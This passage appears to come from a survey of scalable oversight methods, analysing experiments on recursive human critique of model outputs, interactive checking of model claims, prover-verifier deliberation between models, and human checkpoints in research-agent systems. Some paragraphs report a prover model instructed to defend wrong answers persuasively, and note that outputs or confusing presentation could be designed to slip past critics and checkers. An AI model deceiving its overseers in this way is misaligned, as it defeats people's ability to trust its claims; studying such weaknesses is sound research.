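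The instructions for participants include an example in which a reading question asks which of four options does not show the value of handing down traditional crafts. One response chooses A, which is about farm tools. The other chooses B, which is about medical pottery, because the passage mentions only pottery for food and daily life. Two critics choose B. A second-order critic agrees, but points out that one critique gave a weak reason for rejecting A.

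The instructions' example of a poor second-order critique is a single sentence stating that both critics are right and the answer is B. In the experiment, that sentence would have received the same accuracy score as the careful version, because accuracy depends only on the final answer. A rise in accuracy therefore shows that the last person in the chain answered more questions correctly, but not that they were good at finding faults in critiques.

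### Counting the effort

The last person in the chain benefits from other people's work, so comparing them with one person working alone would be unfair. A second-order critique requires two responses, two first-order critiques and the final critique. If each critique takes about as much effort as a response, the whole chain takes the effort of five responses.

A second-order critique counts as five responses, so Wen and colleagues compare it with a majority vote among five responses. They also compare it with a vote among three first-order critiques of the same two responses, because two responses and three critiques make five pieces of work. A third-order critique counts as seven responses.

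The recorded times support this way of counting. In mathematics, responses and critiques each took 14.6 minutes on average, and second-order critiques took 15.5. The whole chain would take about 74 minutes, compared with 73 for five responses.

Another baseline, *naive voting*, takes a majority vote of all the answers the last critic has seen. It is very weak for first-order critiques, where there are only two responses. If they disagree, the researchers break the tie at random, so on average the result is only as accurate as a single response.

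### People criticising people

The first experiments used people at every level. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full time labelling data. They took five multiple-choice tests of 64 questions each, without looking anything up. The researchers randomly assigned them to different levels for different questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Response | Critique | Second-order critique | Vote of five responses | Vote of three critiques |
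|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level on every test. In mathematics, it went from 66% to 83% to 91%. But much of the gain comes from having more people work on each question, since a vote of five responses reached 82%.

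Averaged over the five tests, second-order critiques were 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a vote of five responses, but only 1.6 points (one question in 64) more accurate than a vote of three critiques. Having people criticise answers seems to help, but having someone criticise the critiques was hardly better than asking a third person to criticise the same answers.

The researchers tried third-order critiques on two tests. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.2% in English (four more correct answers) and from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics (two more). A vote of three second-order critiques, which takes the same effort, scored 63.0% in English and 91.2% in mathematics.

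People became more confident at higher levels, and on four of the five tests they also became faster. The time per question in Chinese reading fell from 17.8 minutes for a response to 10.3 for a second-order critique. The task may have been easier, as Wen and colleagues conclude, or people may be quick and confident because the critics before them agree, even when those critics are wrong.

### People criticising a model

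The experiments more relevant to supervising AI are those in which the model is better at the task than the person. Wen and colleagues used the last two multiple-choice questions, usually the hardest, from university entrance exams in mathematics, and reading questions from a test for English majors. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters wrote the responses and critiques. The same participants as before did only the last step.

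The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each result for a person follows the result for the model's work that they were criticising.

| Test and model | Person alone | Model's responses | Person criticising them | Model's critiques | Person criticising them | Model's second-order critiques | Person criticising them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.75 | 46.09 | 53.12 | 47.66 | 56.25 | 50.78 | 54.69 |
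| Mathematics, 72B | 43.75 | 63.28 | 68.75 | 61.72 | 70.31 | 64.06 | 65.62 |
| English, 7B | 34.38 | 52.34 | 59.38 | 61.72 | 67.19 | 64.84 | 64.06 |
| English, 72B | 34.38 | 65.62 | 67.19 | 65.62 | 64.06 | 67.97 | 71.88 |

People did far better with the model's work than without it. Working alone, they answered 43.75% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 68.75% when criticising the larger model's responses and 70.31% when criticising its critiques. Their time per mathematics question changed little, from about 23 minutes alone to 25 with the responses and 21 with the critiques. In English, the larger model's work cut the time from 22 minutes to between 15 and 17.

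These results give much less support to the idea that each further level helps. The increase from 68.75% to 70.31% is a difference of one correct answer, 45 instead of 44. Adding a level lowered accuracy in four of eight cases. The largest drop was in mathematics with the larger model, where accuracy fell from 70.31% to 65.62% when people criticised second-order critiques. Over all four rows, people were right 62.1% of the time when criticising responses, 64.5% when criticising critiques and 64.1% at the next level.

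In two cases, both in English, people were less accurate than the work they were criticising. They scored 64.06% on the smaller model's second-order critiques, which were 64.84% accurate, and 64.06% on the larger model's critiques, which were 65.62% accurate.

### Is the person better than the model?

Wen and colleagues conclude that recursive critique lets people supervise a model that outperforms them. Their main evidence is that people were usually more accurate than the model's previous outputs. The largest gain was 8.59 percentage points, but each gain is based on only a few questions.

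If the true accuracy is p, the standard error of a score on 64 questions is √(p(1 − p)/64). For a score of about 70%, this is 5.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points in each direction. In mathematics, the difference between working alone and criticising the larger model's responses is 25 points, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Most of the gains over the model are about one standard error or less.

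Comparing the person and the model on the same questions can be more precise than this suggests, because questions that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. If they are equally good and exactly one of them is right on 20 of the 64 questions, the standard error of the difference is about √20/64, or 7 points. With 10 such questions, it is 4.9 points. Even the largest gain is less than two standard errors in either case.

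People scored higher than the model's previous outputs in ten of twelve comparisons, with an average gain of 4.2 points across all twelve. Together, these results are stronger evidence of a small real advantage than any single comparison. But they are not independent, because the same people produced them and both models were given the same tests.

The comparison also favours the person. The person sees two outputs from the model, but the model's score is the average accuracy of a single output. If the two outputs disagree, the person knows that at least one is wrong. Suppose exactly one is right on 30% of the questions. A person who picks the right one on 68% of those questions, and accepts the answer whenever the outputs agree, would beat the model's average by about 5.5 points. Choosing between the answers is useful, but this person would never catch a mistake that both outputs share.

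It would be fairer to compare the person with a model that has read the same two outputs. The table allows eight such comparisons, all at the first two levels. People did better in six of them, and their average lead was 2.7 points, less than two questions in 64. One exception was the smaller model's English responses, where people's critiques were right 59.38% of the time and the model's own were right 61.72%.

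Even if the lead is real, achieving it takes a lot of human time. In mathematics with the larger model, people who criticised the critiques were right 6.25 percentage points more often than the model doing the same job, or one extra correct answer for every 16 questions. At about 21 minutes per question, each extra correct answer takes a person between five and six hours.

Wen and colleagues also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because outputs that never vary are unsuitable for testing the method. This leaves the questions on which a person has the best chance of improving on the model. If the model is always right, a person can only do worse, and if it is always wrong, the person has to find an answer that the model never gives. If the remaining questions made up 30% of a full exam, a gain of 8 points on them and none elsewhere would raise the overall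 score by only 2.4 points.

The experiments with people and models also lack the effort-matched vote that Wen and colleagues used when only people took part. This comparison would be important because sampling five responses from a model costs far less than 20 minutes of human time. The vote might not perform better, since it makes results worse on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

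### Models criticising models

Wen and colleagues also had models do every step, using five collections of questions, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. In most settings, critiques and higher-order critiques were not much better than the original responses. They then looked at harder questions, which a model had answered correctly at least once in ten tries but less than 70% of the time. On the hard mathematics questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 31.7% for responses to 34.6% for critiques, then to 35.2% and 35.9% for the next two levels of critique.

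Some of the first increase could come from how the researchers chose the questions. Questions chosen because a model did badly in ten tries will include some where it was just unlucky, and almost any new attempt is likely to do better. This effect would explain the later increases less easily, but those are less than one point each.

Another test measured how often a model answered correctly after reading two responses. Qwen2.5-14B was right 55.5% of the time when one response was right and the other wrong, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Google's Gemma2 9B did better when both responses were wrong, answering correctly 13.6% of the time, but it was right only 64.3% of the time when both were right.

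The instructions may have made recovery harder. The models had to identify which person's answer was correct, whereas human critics were explicitly allowed to reject both. Still, the results show how a chain of critiques can fail when both initial responses contain the same mistake. If the critics choose between them, further levels will repeat the mistake. A person can catch it only by solving enough of the problem to notice, and the method is supposed to make that work unnecessary.

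Wen and colleagues suggest training models to identify critical errors and to write more varied critiques. Varied critiques might make it less likely that all the critics share a mistake. They also warn that the method could give people false confidence, and that someone could design outputs to get past a chain of critics. Their experiments did not test critics that tried to mislead the person.

### Later tests with other models

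Several studies from 2026 test related ideas, but none repeats the experiment in which people criticised a model's critiques at successive levels. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) examines the assumption that criticising an answer is easier than producing one. It compares eight weaker models with GPT-5.4, which it uses as a substitute for the correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but as a critic it agreed with GPT-5.4 in 95.3% of its verdicts. Agreement was between 88% and 96% for all eight models.

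This is better evidence for the first step of the chain than for the later ones, because the models were criticising answers. The agreement rate also does not by itself show how well a model can tell a good answer from a bad one. If 95% of the answers in a set are wrong, a critic that rejects everything will be right 95% of the time.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests that a second round of criticism may add little. In its experiments on code and logic, a weaker model judged a stronger model's solution after reading a critic's arguments. Letting the two sides rebut each other worked no better than showing the judge the solution and the critic's opening speech. Some judges did not improve with debate at all, either because they summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it or because they could already tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the critic could.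 The judges were models, so people might make better use of rebuttals.

Other researchers are trying to make models better at judging critiques. *ReflectRM* (2026) has a reward model compare two of its own critiques before choosing between two responses. In one example, the critiques favoured different responses, and the model selected the critique that favoured the correct one. *Counsel* (2026) provides human ratings of model judges' critiques of AI agents' work and of the judges' final decisions. Researchers could use these ratings to train a model to evaluate critiques. People would then write higher-order critiques for a sample of cases, and the model would write the rest. The ratings also address a weakness in Wen and colleagues' method, because they cover whether a critique was sound as well as whether its conclusion was right.

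Bad critiques can make an answer worse. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) used weak models' critiques to improve stronger models' answers, and found that reliable improvement depended on good critiques. Its training method therefore filters out poor critiques before the stronger model learns from them. The weak critic's suggestions must not mislead the stronger model, but the critic does not have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is correct.

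In a small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people evaluated an AI-generated critique of a paper submitted to ICLR 2025. All four found this easier than writing a normal review. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement may mean that the critique helped them see the paper's real quality, or that its choice of issues influenced all four in the same way. In the second case, four people who read one critique would provide less independent evidence than four who each reviewed the paper themselves.

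## A person questions a model and checks its answers

A person can question a model, asking it to justify a step or find a record, and then check the reply. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people could only read what the model had already written. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang and colleagues work out when such checks justify accepting a claim that the person could not have established alone. The model is the generator, and the person is both challenger and judge. This resembles consultancy, in which one party argues for a single answer, except that only passed checks count toward acceptance, however persuasive the model is.

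### The protocol

Suppose a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser questions one point, such as whether a speaker can attend both a keynote and a panel. The model has to cite the two entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If the panel starts at 10:15 but the keynote doesn't end until 10:30, the organiser rejects the claim. If the sessions don't overlap, the organiser can accept the claim or question something else.

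The claim stays fixed during a review. If the model changes the schedule, a new review begins, because the earlier checks concerned a different schedule. The organiser has a limited number of rounds and rejects the claim if the rounds run out before enough checks have passed, so a rejected claim may still be true. Clarifying questions use up rounds but add no evidence.

The guarantees depend on three probabilities:

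- q is the highest chance that a correctly run check passes a false claim.
- c is the lowest chance that the person runs the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model answers adequately, meaning truthfully and in enough detail for a true claim to pass.

### What a passed check is worth

A false claim fails if the person runs the check correctly and the check exposes the problem. The chance of both is at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

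b = 1 − c(1 − q).

For example, if q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, then b is 0.55. This bound is for the worst case of human error, in which a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake.

The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/b, and a failed check ends the review. To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to δ, the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ. For a 5% limit, the score has to reach 20. With b = 0.55, five passes bring it to 19.9, so the person needs a sixth.

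This works because the score behaves like a gambler's money. If the claim is false, each round multiplies the money by 1/b with probability at most b and otherwise leaves the gambler with nothing, so on average the gambler never gains. Someone who starts with $1 and plays only such games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a higher chance would make their average holding more than $1. The guarantee holds even if the model bases its answers on earlier questions, provided that b is a valid bound after every possible conversation.

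A score of 20 does not mean that an accepted claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose that only 100 of a model's 1,000 claims are true, and that the person accepts all of these and 5% of the false ones. Of the 145 claims the person accepts, 45 (31%) are false.

True claims can also fail, because the model may cite the wrong record or the person may misread the right one. A true claim passes each round with probability at least ac, so it survives n rounds with probability at least

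a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₙcₙ.

If a is 0.99 and c is 0.98 in every round, a true claim's minimum chance of surviving is 97% for one round but only 74% for ten.

Longer reviews therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model always answers adequately and q is 0.2. The person runs the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and this rate falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. The aim is to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones.

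| Number of checks | Upper limit on accepting a false claim | Upper limit on rejecting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% |
| 11 | Below 0.0001% | 19.9% |
| 12 | Below 0.0001% | 22.0% |

Any review with 2 to 11 checks meets both targets. After more than 11 checks, the person becomes too likely to reject a true claim.

Zhang and colleagues also model how a person's reliability might depend on the work involved:

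c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ/r(ξ)).

Here e is the effort spent on the check, ξ is the person's expertise, and ℓ is the cognitive load, or how much the person has to read and keep in mind. More effort and expertise raise f, and more expertise also raises r, which reduces the effect of load. Fatigue limits the number of rounds. If the person divides a fixed amount of effort among the checks, a longer review also makes each check less reliable. With the values Zhang and colleagues chose, 20 units of effort are enough for reviews of two to four checks, and 180 units are enough for two to ten. They chose the formula and its values for illustration and did not measure them.

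### A schedule with one conflict

Suppose the conference has ten sessions. The organiser has to check that each session's speakers and room are available, which makes 10 requirements. The organiser also has to check each of the 45 pairs of sessions for a clash of speakers and a clash of rooms, which adds 90 more, for a total of 100.

If the schedule has one conflict, a requirement chosen at random has a 1% chance of revealing it, so q is 0.99. An organiser who makes no mistakes needs 299 passed checks before the chance of missing the conflict falls below 5%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. If the organiser runs 90% of checks correctly, the number rises to 332. With 20 rounds, an organiser who makes no mistakes has an 18% chance of finding the conflict.

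A review this long can also lead the organiser to reject a correct schedule. If the model always answers adequately and the organiser makes one mistake in every thousand checks, a correct schedule is guaranteed only a 74% chance of passing all 299 rounds.

Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker than the random method, partly because the random method can pick the same requirement again. Without repeats, a perfect organiser would need 95 checks. Several conflicts would be easier to find than one, but an organiser who doesn't know how many there are has to plan for one.

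Questioning whatever looks suspicious might find the conflict much sooner, but such questions don't strengthen Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, because the model's answers can influence what looks suspicious. The organiser can combine the two methods by choosing a random requirement with a fixed probability and following up on suspicions the rest of the time. If one question in five is random and the organiser runs 90% of checks correctly, the guarantee requires 1,663 passes.

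### A matrix product

Random checks work much better when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. In Zhang and colleagues' other example, a model gives C as the product of two matrices, A and B. Each matrix is a 20 × 20 table of numbers, and the arithmetic uses only remainders after division by 101.

The person generates a random list t of 20 zeros and ones and asks the model for Bt, A(Bt) and Ct. A calculation tool recomputes all three. The check passes if the model's answers are right and A(Bt) equals Ct, as it must if C is correct.

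If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Changing the kth number in t from 0 to 1 changes the jth number in Dt by that entry, so that number cannot be zero both times. The possible lists therefore form pairs, and at least one list in each pair exposes the error. This makes q at most 1/2, even if only one of the 400 numbers in C is wrong. The mathematician Rusins Freivalds published this check in 1977.

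Zhang and colleagues cap the chance of accepting a wrong product at 5% and the chance of rejecting a right one at 10%. They assume the model answers each random check adequately 99% of the time, and they take the person's reliability from the effort model. The table shows what their formulas give for reviews with the same total effort.

| Review | Upper limit on accepting a wrong product | Lower limit on accepting a right product |
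|---|---|---|
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Only the review with five random checks meets both targets. A full multiplication would catch every error if the person did it correctly, but under the model of human effort the chance of that is only 93.8%, so a wrong product could pass up to 6.2% of the time.

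This result depends heavily on the assumed cognitive load, which is 0.20 for the full multiplication and at most 0.014 for a random check. If the load of the full multiplication were 0.10, a person doing it would accept a wrong product at most 3.4% of the time and a right one at least 96.6% of the time. The first figure is still within the limit, and the second is better than for five random checks. The bound is also pessimistic about full multiplication, because someone who makes an arithmetic slip will usually get a result that doesn't match the model's wrong answer either, and so will still reject it. They are more likely to accept a wrong product by overlooking a mismatch.

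Random checks save more work with larger matrices. For matrices with d rows and columns, a full multiplication takes d/15 times as many arithmetic operations as five random checks. That is only a third more when d is 20, but about 67 times as many when d is 1,000.

### When the model's answers matter

The examples show the value of small checks but not of questioning a model. The organiser could look up the records alone, and the calculation tool could test the matrices without the model's replies.

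A model's replies can themselves be evidence for its claim, as in *graph non-isomorphism*, a standard problem in computer science. Suppose a model claims that two networks are different, and not just the same network with its points relabelled. A checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the model which one it was. A sufficiently capable model can always tell if the networks differ, but it can only guess if they are the same, and its chance of getting ten right in a row is then less than 0.1%. The checker can mark each answer just by remembering which network it picked, even though working out the answer can be very hard.

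Few everyday claims have such a test. A programmer could try random file paths on the file-opening function described earlier, but q can't be calculated because nobody knows what share of paths would expose the flaw. For the earlier argument with one false step in 1,000, q is known, but the person would have to check 2,995 random steps and find no errors to meet a 5% error limit, even if they could judge every step perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also exclude creative work and contested judgements, which have no agreed truth to check against.

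In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi also study single-model protocols, but they give people a different role. Their method treats the task as a computation that sometimes requires a human judgement, and an algorithm does the checking. The human judgements define what is correct, so the theory has no equivalent of c. Zhang and colleagues' approach allows for human mistakes, but someone has to find out how often people make them.

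### How reliably people and models do their part

Experiments suggest that people are less reliable than Zhang and colleagues assume in their examples. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 125 university students who checked solutions to primary-school and middle-school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, and each solution had four to seven steps. Some students read ordinary text, while others used interactive versions, such as a diagram that linked the steps.

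Students correctly judged 73.5% of the solutions with ordinary text and 85.6% with the diagram. They identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the diagram, and took about a minute per solution with either. Calling every solution wrong would have been correct 90% of the time, so how often students found the faulty step is more informative than how often they judged the solution correctly.

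The students were judging whole solutions, which may be harder than running one prescribed check. But the guarantee depends heavily on c. If a person ran each matrix check correctly 85% of the time, they would need six passes to meet the 5% limit. A correct product would then be guaranteed only a 36% chance of acceptance, compared with 91% in Zhang and colleagues' example.

The formats produced different results even though their content was the same, so a model could help a false claim pass by giving accurate but confusing answers. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee therefore needs a value of c that holds however the model presents its replies, which an average success rate from an experiment does not provide.

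People make mistakes even when comparing simple records. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* reports on 412 undergraduates who looked for planted errors in data sheets. According to the paper, entering the data twice catches more errors than checking by eye but takes substantially longer. An organiser who compares schedule entries by eye might make similar mistakes.

Models do not always answer adequately either. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could prove true claims to a program that asked questions under fixed rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded in an average of 21 out of 40 cases that required several rounds, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in about nine. The researchers chose difficult problems and set a time limit, so these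 figures are weak evidence of how models would do on easier questions. They also measure success over a whole review, whereas *a* applies to a single round.

Some failures had little to do with the mathematics. In eight cases, Sol found the right method but failed to complete the proof. Advice on following the protocol, such as recording the program's messages and leaving time for the final answer, raised Terra's total from nine cases to 14. Instructions from an expert's perspective, which explained how the problem was built and suggested a strategy, raised it to 22. This suggests that a knowledgeable person can both check a model's answers and help it defend a true claim.

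### Judging an argument one step at a time

Splitting an argument into steps is useful only if people can judge each step reliably. The research organisation Ought tested whether they can, using film reviews, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims, each with its own quotations. Another expert chose quotations that might undermine each step.

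Each judge saw one step without the rest of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be true given the evidence. At least four people judged every step. The researchers combined these estimates and accepted the main claim only if every step scored above a threshold. They collected 2,722 judgements about 49 arguments.

The table shows the results after the researchers chose thresholds to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

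| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 8% | 0% |
| The claim with quotations | 36% | 8% |
| Separate steps, with smaller claims and quotations | 42% | 4% |

Judging separate steps rejected nearly all the false claims but also more than half the true ones, which is the trade-off Zhang and colleagues describe. The arguments in the last row had about four steps each, so that rejection rate for true claims is what one would expect if each step of a true argument independently had an 81% chance of passing.

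Even this result is fragile, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the data. With less strict thresholds, they accepted about a third of the false claims and still rejected half of the true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, even when it was false.

Many of the steps were also hard to judge in isolation, even though dividing the argument had reduced the amount of reading. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which called the characters "kids" and "brats", sounded convincing. Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, but the opposing expert could not show this in a 200-character quotation. Judges also often failed to notice when evidence for part of a claim was missing.

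The judges could not ask questions, though doing so might have helped with both problems. If a judge had asked how old the activists were, an honest respondent could have pointed out that one was a college graduate. Ought hoped that larger arguments with simpler steps would work better, but it had ended these experiments by the end of 2019.

### Models in both roles

Zhang and colleagues report tests of questioning in which no person took part. The tests use *Prover-Verifier Deliberation*, a two-model protocol from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The other, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. The prover can change its answer when challenged.

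Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. They tested this rule on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test covering many subjects.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of these | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
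| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

For the Claude and GPT pairs, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer on GPQA Diamond was correct, although Zhang and colleagues later gave different figures for the Claude pair, reporting 93.5% accuracy for the 55% of answers accepted unchanged. On Humanity's Last Exam, the Claude pair's accepted answers were less accurate than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues think the verifier challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. A person who questions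 only the familiar parts of an argument could make the same mistake.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is simpler than deliberation and did at least as well in one comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA Diamond question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 72% of questions, and the unanimous answers were correct on 91.5% of those. This took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the deliberation in the table. The two methods caught partly different errors. With a stricter version of the deliberation protocol, which requires at least one challenge, accuracy was 96.3% on the questions where both methods signalled confidence.

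Zhang and colleagues also instructed the Claude prover to defend wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. The verifier accepted 6.1% of these answers, or 9.1% when the prover was also told to be convincing and that the verifier was a smaller model. In the ordinary runs, the verifier accepted seven of the prover's 47 honest mistakes, or 15%. Honest mistakes may be harder to catch because they tend to occur on questions that are difficult for both models. None of these rates can serve as q, because q has to hold for every strategy the prover might use.

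Zhang and colleagues propose testing whether questioning a model helps people by comparing three ways of reviewing the same claims with the same total effort. Some participants would check each claim as a whole, some would make smaller checks using evidence they are given, and some would make the same smaller checks but ask a model for the evidence. Comparing the first two groups would show whether smaller checks help, and comparing the last two would show whether questioning the model adds anything.

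## A person works alongside research agents

A person can take part in some stages of a research project and leave the rest to models. *Research agents* are models that search the literature, propose ideas, run experiments and decide what to try next. Two systems from 2025 let a person step in while the agents work. Agent Laboratory carries out a research idea that a person supplies, and Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test.

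### Agent Laboratory's two modes

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for machine-learning research. Its agents have roles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer. They review the literature, plan an experiment, prepare the data, run the experiment, interpret the results and write a report. Three model reviewers then score the report, and the PhD agent decides whether to finish or go back to an earlier stage.

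In autonomous mode, the person only supplies the idea. In co-pilot mode, the person supplies the idea and also challenges the agents' work. The agents stop after each stage so that the person can read what they produced and judge whether it is good enough. The person then either lets them continue or has them repeat the stage with notes, such as the name of a paper they missed.

To test autonomous mode, the researchers had the system write 15 papers, one for each combination of five questions and three OpenAI models. Ten volunteer PhD students reviewed three papers each. For co-pilot mode, each participant guided one paper on a topic of their own and another on one of the five questions. The average ratings for each kind of paper are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests there were four participants and eight papers. The participants rated their own papers, and outside researchers rated them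 too.

The table shows the average ratings on the criteria that NeurIPS reviewers use. The co-pilot papers relied mainly on the model o1-mini, so the fairest comparison is with the autonomous papers that used o1-mini.

| Criterion | Autonomous, rated by PhD students | Co-pilot, rated by participants | Co-pilot, rated by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.13 | 2.75 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.7 | 2.25 | 2.38 |
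| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.88 | 2.63 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.13 |
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.13 | 4.38 |

The outside raters found the co-pilot papers sounder and clearer than the autonomous ones but no more significant. The co-pilot papers still scored well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024. The paper's abstract says that human feedback "significantly improves" the research, which is a strong claim for a gain of about half a point on so few papers. Half of the co-pilot papers were also on topics that the autonomous system never attempted, although the outside raters scored the half that shared its questions slightly higher, at 4.5.

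A different set of questions gave the opposite result. Participants rated the quality of their papers' experiments at 2.38 out of 5, while the PhD students had given the autonomous o1-mini papers 3.2. Participants also found the tool less useful, at 3.75 compared with 4.3. In their comments, they said it was hard to get the agents to carry out exactly what they had in mind. Someone who knows the planned experiment will notice departures from it that an outside reader can't see.

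Schmidgall and colleagues report cost and running time by model, but not by mode. A paper cost $2.33 and took 19 minutes with GPT-4o, $7.51 and an hour with o1-mini, and $13.10 and 103 minutes with o1-preview. A co-pilot who sends work back adds to both. With o1-mini, rerunning the experiments would cost about $1 and take 35 minutes. But the co-pilot's time is probably the larger expense, since three minutes of reading by someone paid $150 an hour costs about as much as an o1-mini paper.

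The strongest argument for having a person at the checkpoints is that the system's own reviewers were far too generous, giving the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 where PhD students gave them 3.8. Agents that rely on such scores may stop working on a paper that people would reject. Some experiments also ended with 0% accuracy for every method tested, and the agents ran out of steps before fixing them. A person who looked at the results would probably have noticed the problem. *AgentRxiv* (2025), a follow-up, used only the autonomous mode, so it does not provide a second comparison.

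### Where an expert enters Co-Scientist

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe a system that proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. They built Co-Scientist from several agents that all use Google's Gemini 2.0 models. One agent generates hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them in a tournament. Others refine the leading hypotheses and look for patterns in the reviews.

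The tournament ranks hypotheses by Elo rating, a system used to rank chess players. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses one. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time. To compare two leading hypotheses, the ranking agent simulates a debate, arguing over them for several turns before naming the better one. It compares weaker hypotheses more quickly.

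An expert can contribute at five points.

| What the expert supplies | What the agents do with it |
|---|---|
| A research goal, with any constraints, papers or data | Turn it into criteria for generating and judging hypotheses |
| A change to the goal after seeing some results | Work toward the new goal |
| A hypothesis | Enter it in the tournament, where they can also combine it with others |
| A review of a hypothesis | Use it in ranking and improving hypotheses |
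| A final choice from the ranked list | Nothing more, since the expert now takes the idea to the laboratory |

An expert's hypothesis has to win debates like any other hypothesis. The agents can try to improve it, but each revision enters the tournament as a new hypothesis and leaves the original unchanged, so a bad revision cannot replace a good hypothesis.

A review can have a wider effect than a hypothesis. Suppose an expert points out that a proposed drug for a brain disease cannot pass from the blood into the brain. This counts against the drug, but one of the agents also summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. If the problem keeps coming up, the reviewing agents will check every later drug for it, and the expert will have influenced reviews of hypotheses that the expert never read.

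Gottweis and colleagues tested whether expert ideas help by asking seven biomedical experts for 15 research goals and their own best guesses at solutions. As the agents refined these guesses, the guesses' Elo ratings at first rose about as fast as those of the system's own hypotheses and then overtook them. This suggests that a person's idea can be a better starting point than a model's, but the system itself assigned the ratings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of exam questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is some evidence that the ratings are meaningful, though choosing among exam answers is different from predicting which untested hypothesis is true.

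The experts also compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three other models on 11 of the goals, without knowing which was which. They ranked it first overall, but its average rank was 2.36, and random ranking would average 2.5.

Laboratory tests are better evidence that the hypotheses were useful. For acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists read the 30 top-ranked proposals for reusing existing drugs and picked five to test, three of which inhibited the cancer cells. Experts picked three more from a second list of drugs with no earlier evidence against this disease, and one worked in several types of leukaemia cell. An expert spent less than an hour writing the goal for the leukaemia study and about three hours on the final review. But the tests covered only drugs that the experts picked. Testing some that they rejected would show whether their choices were better than the system's ranking.

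### Proposing methods

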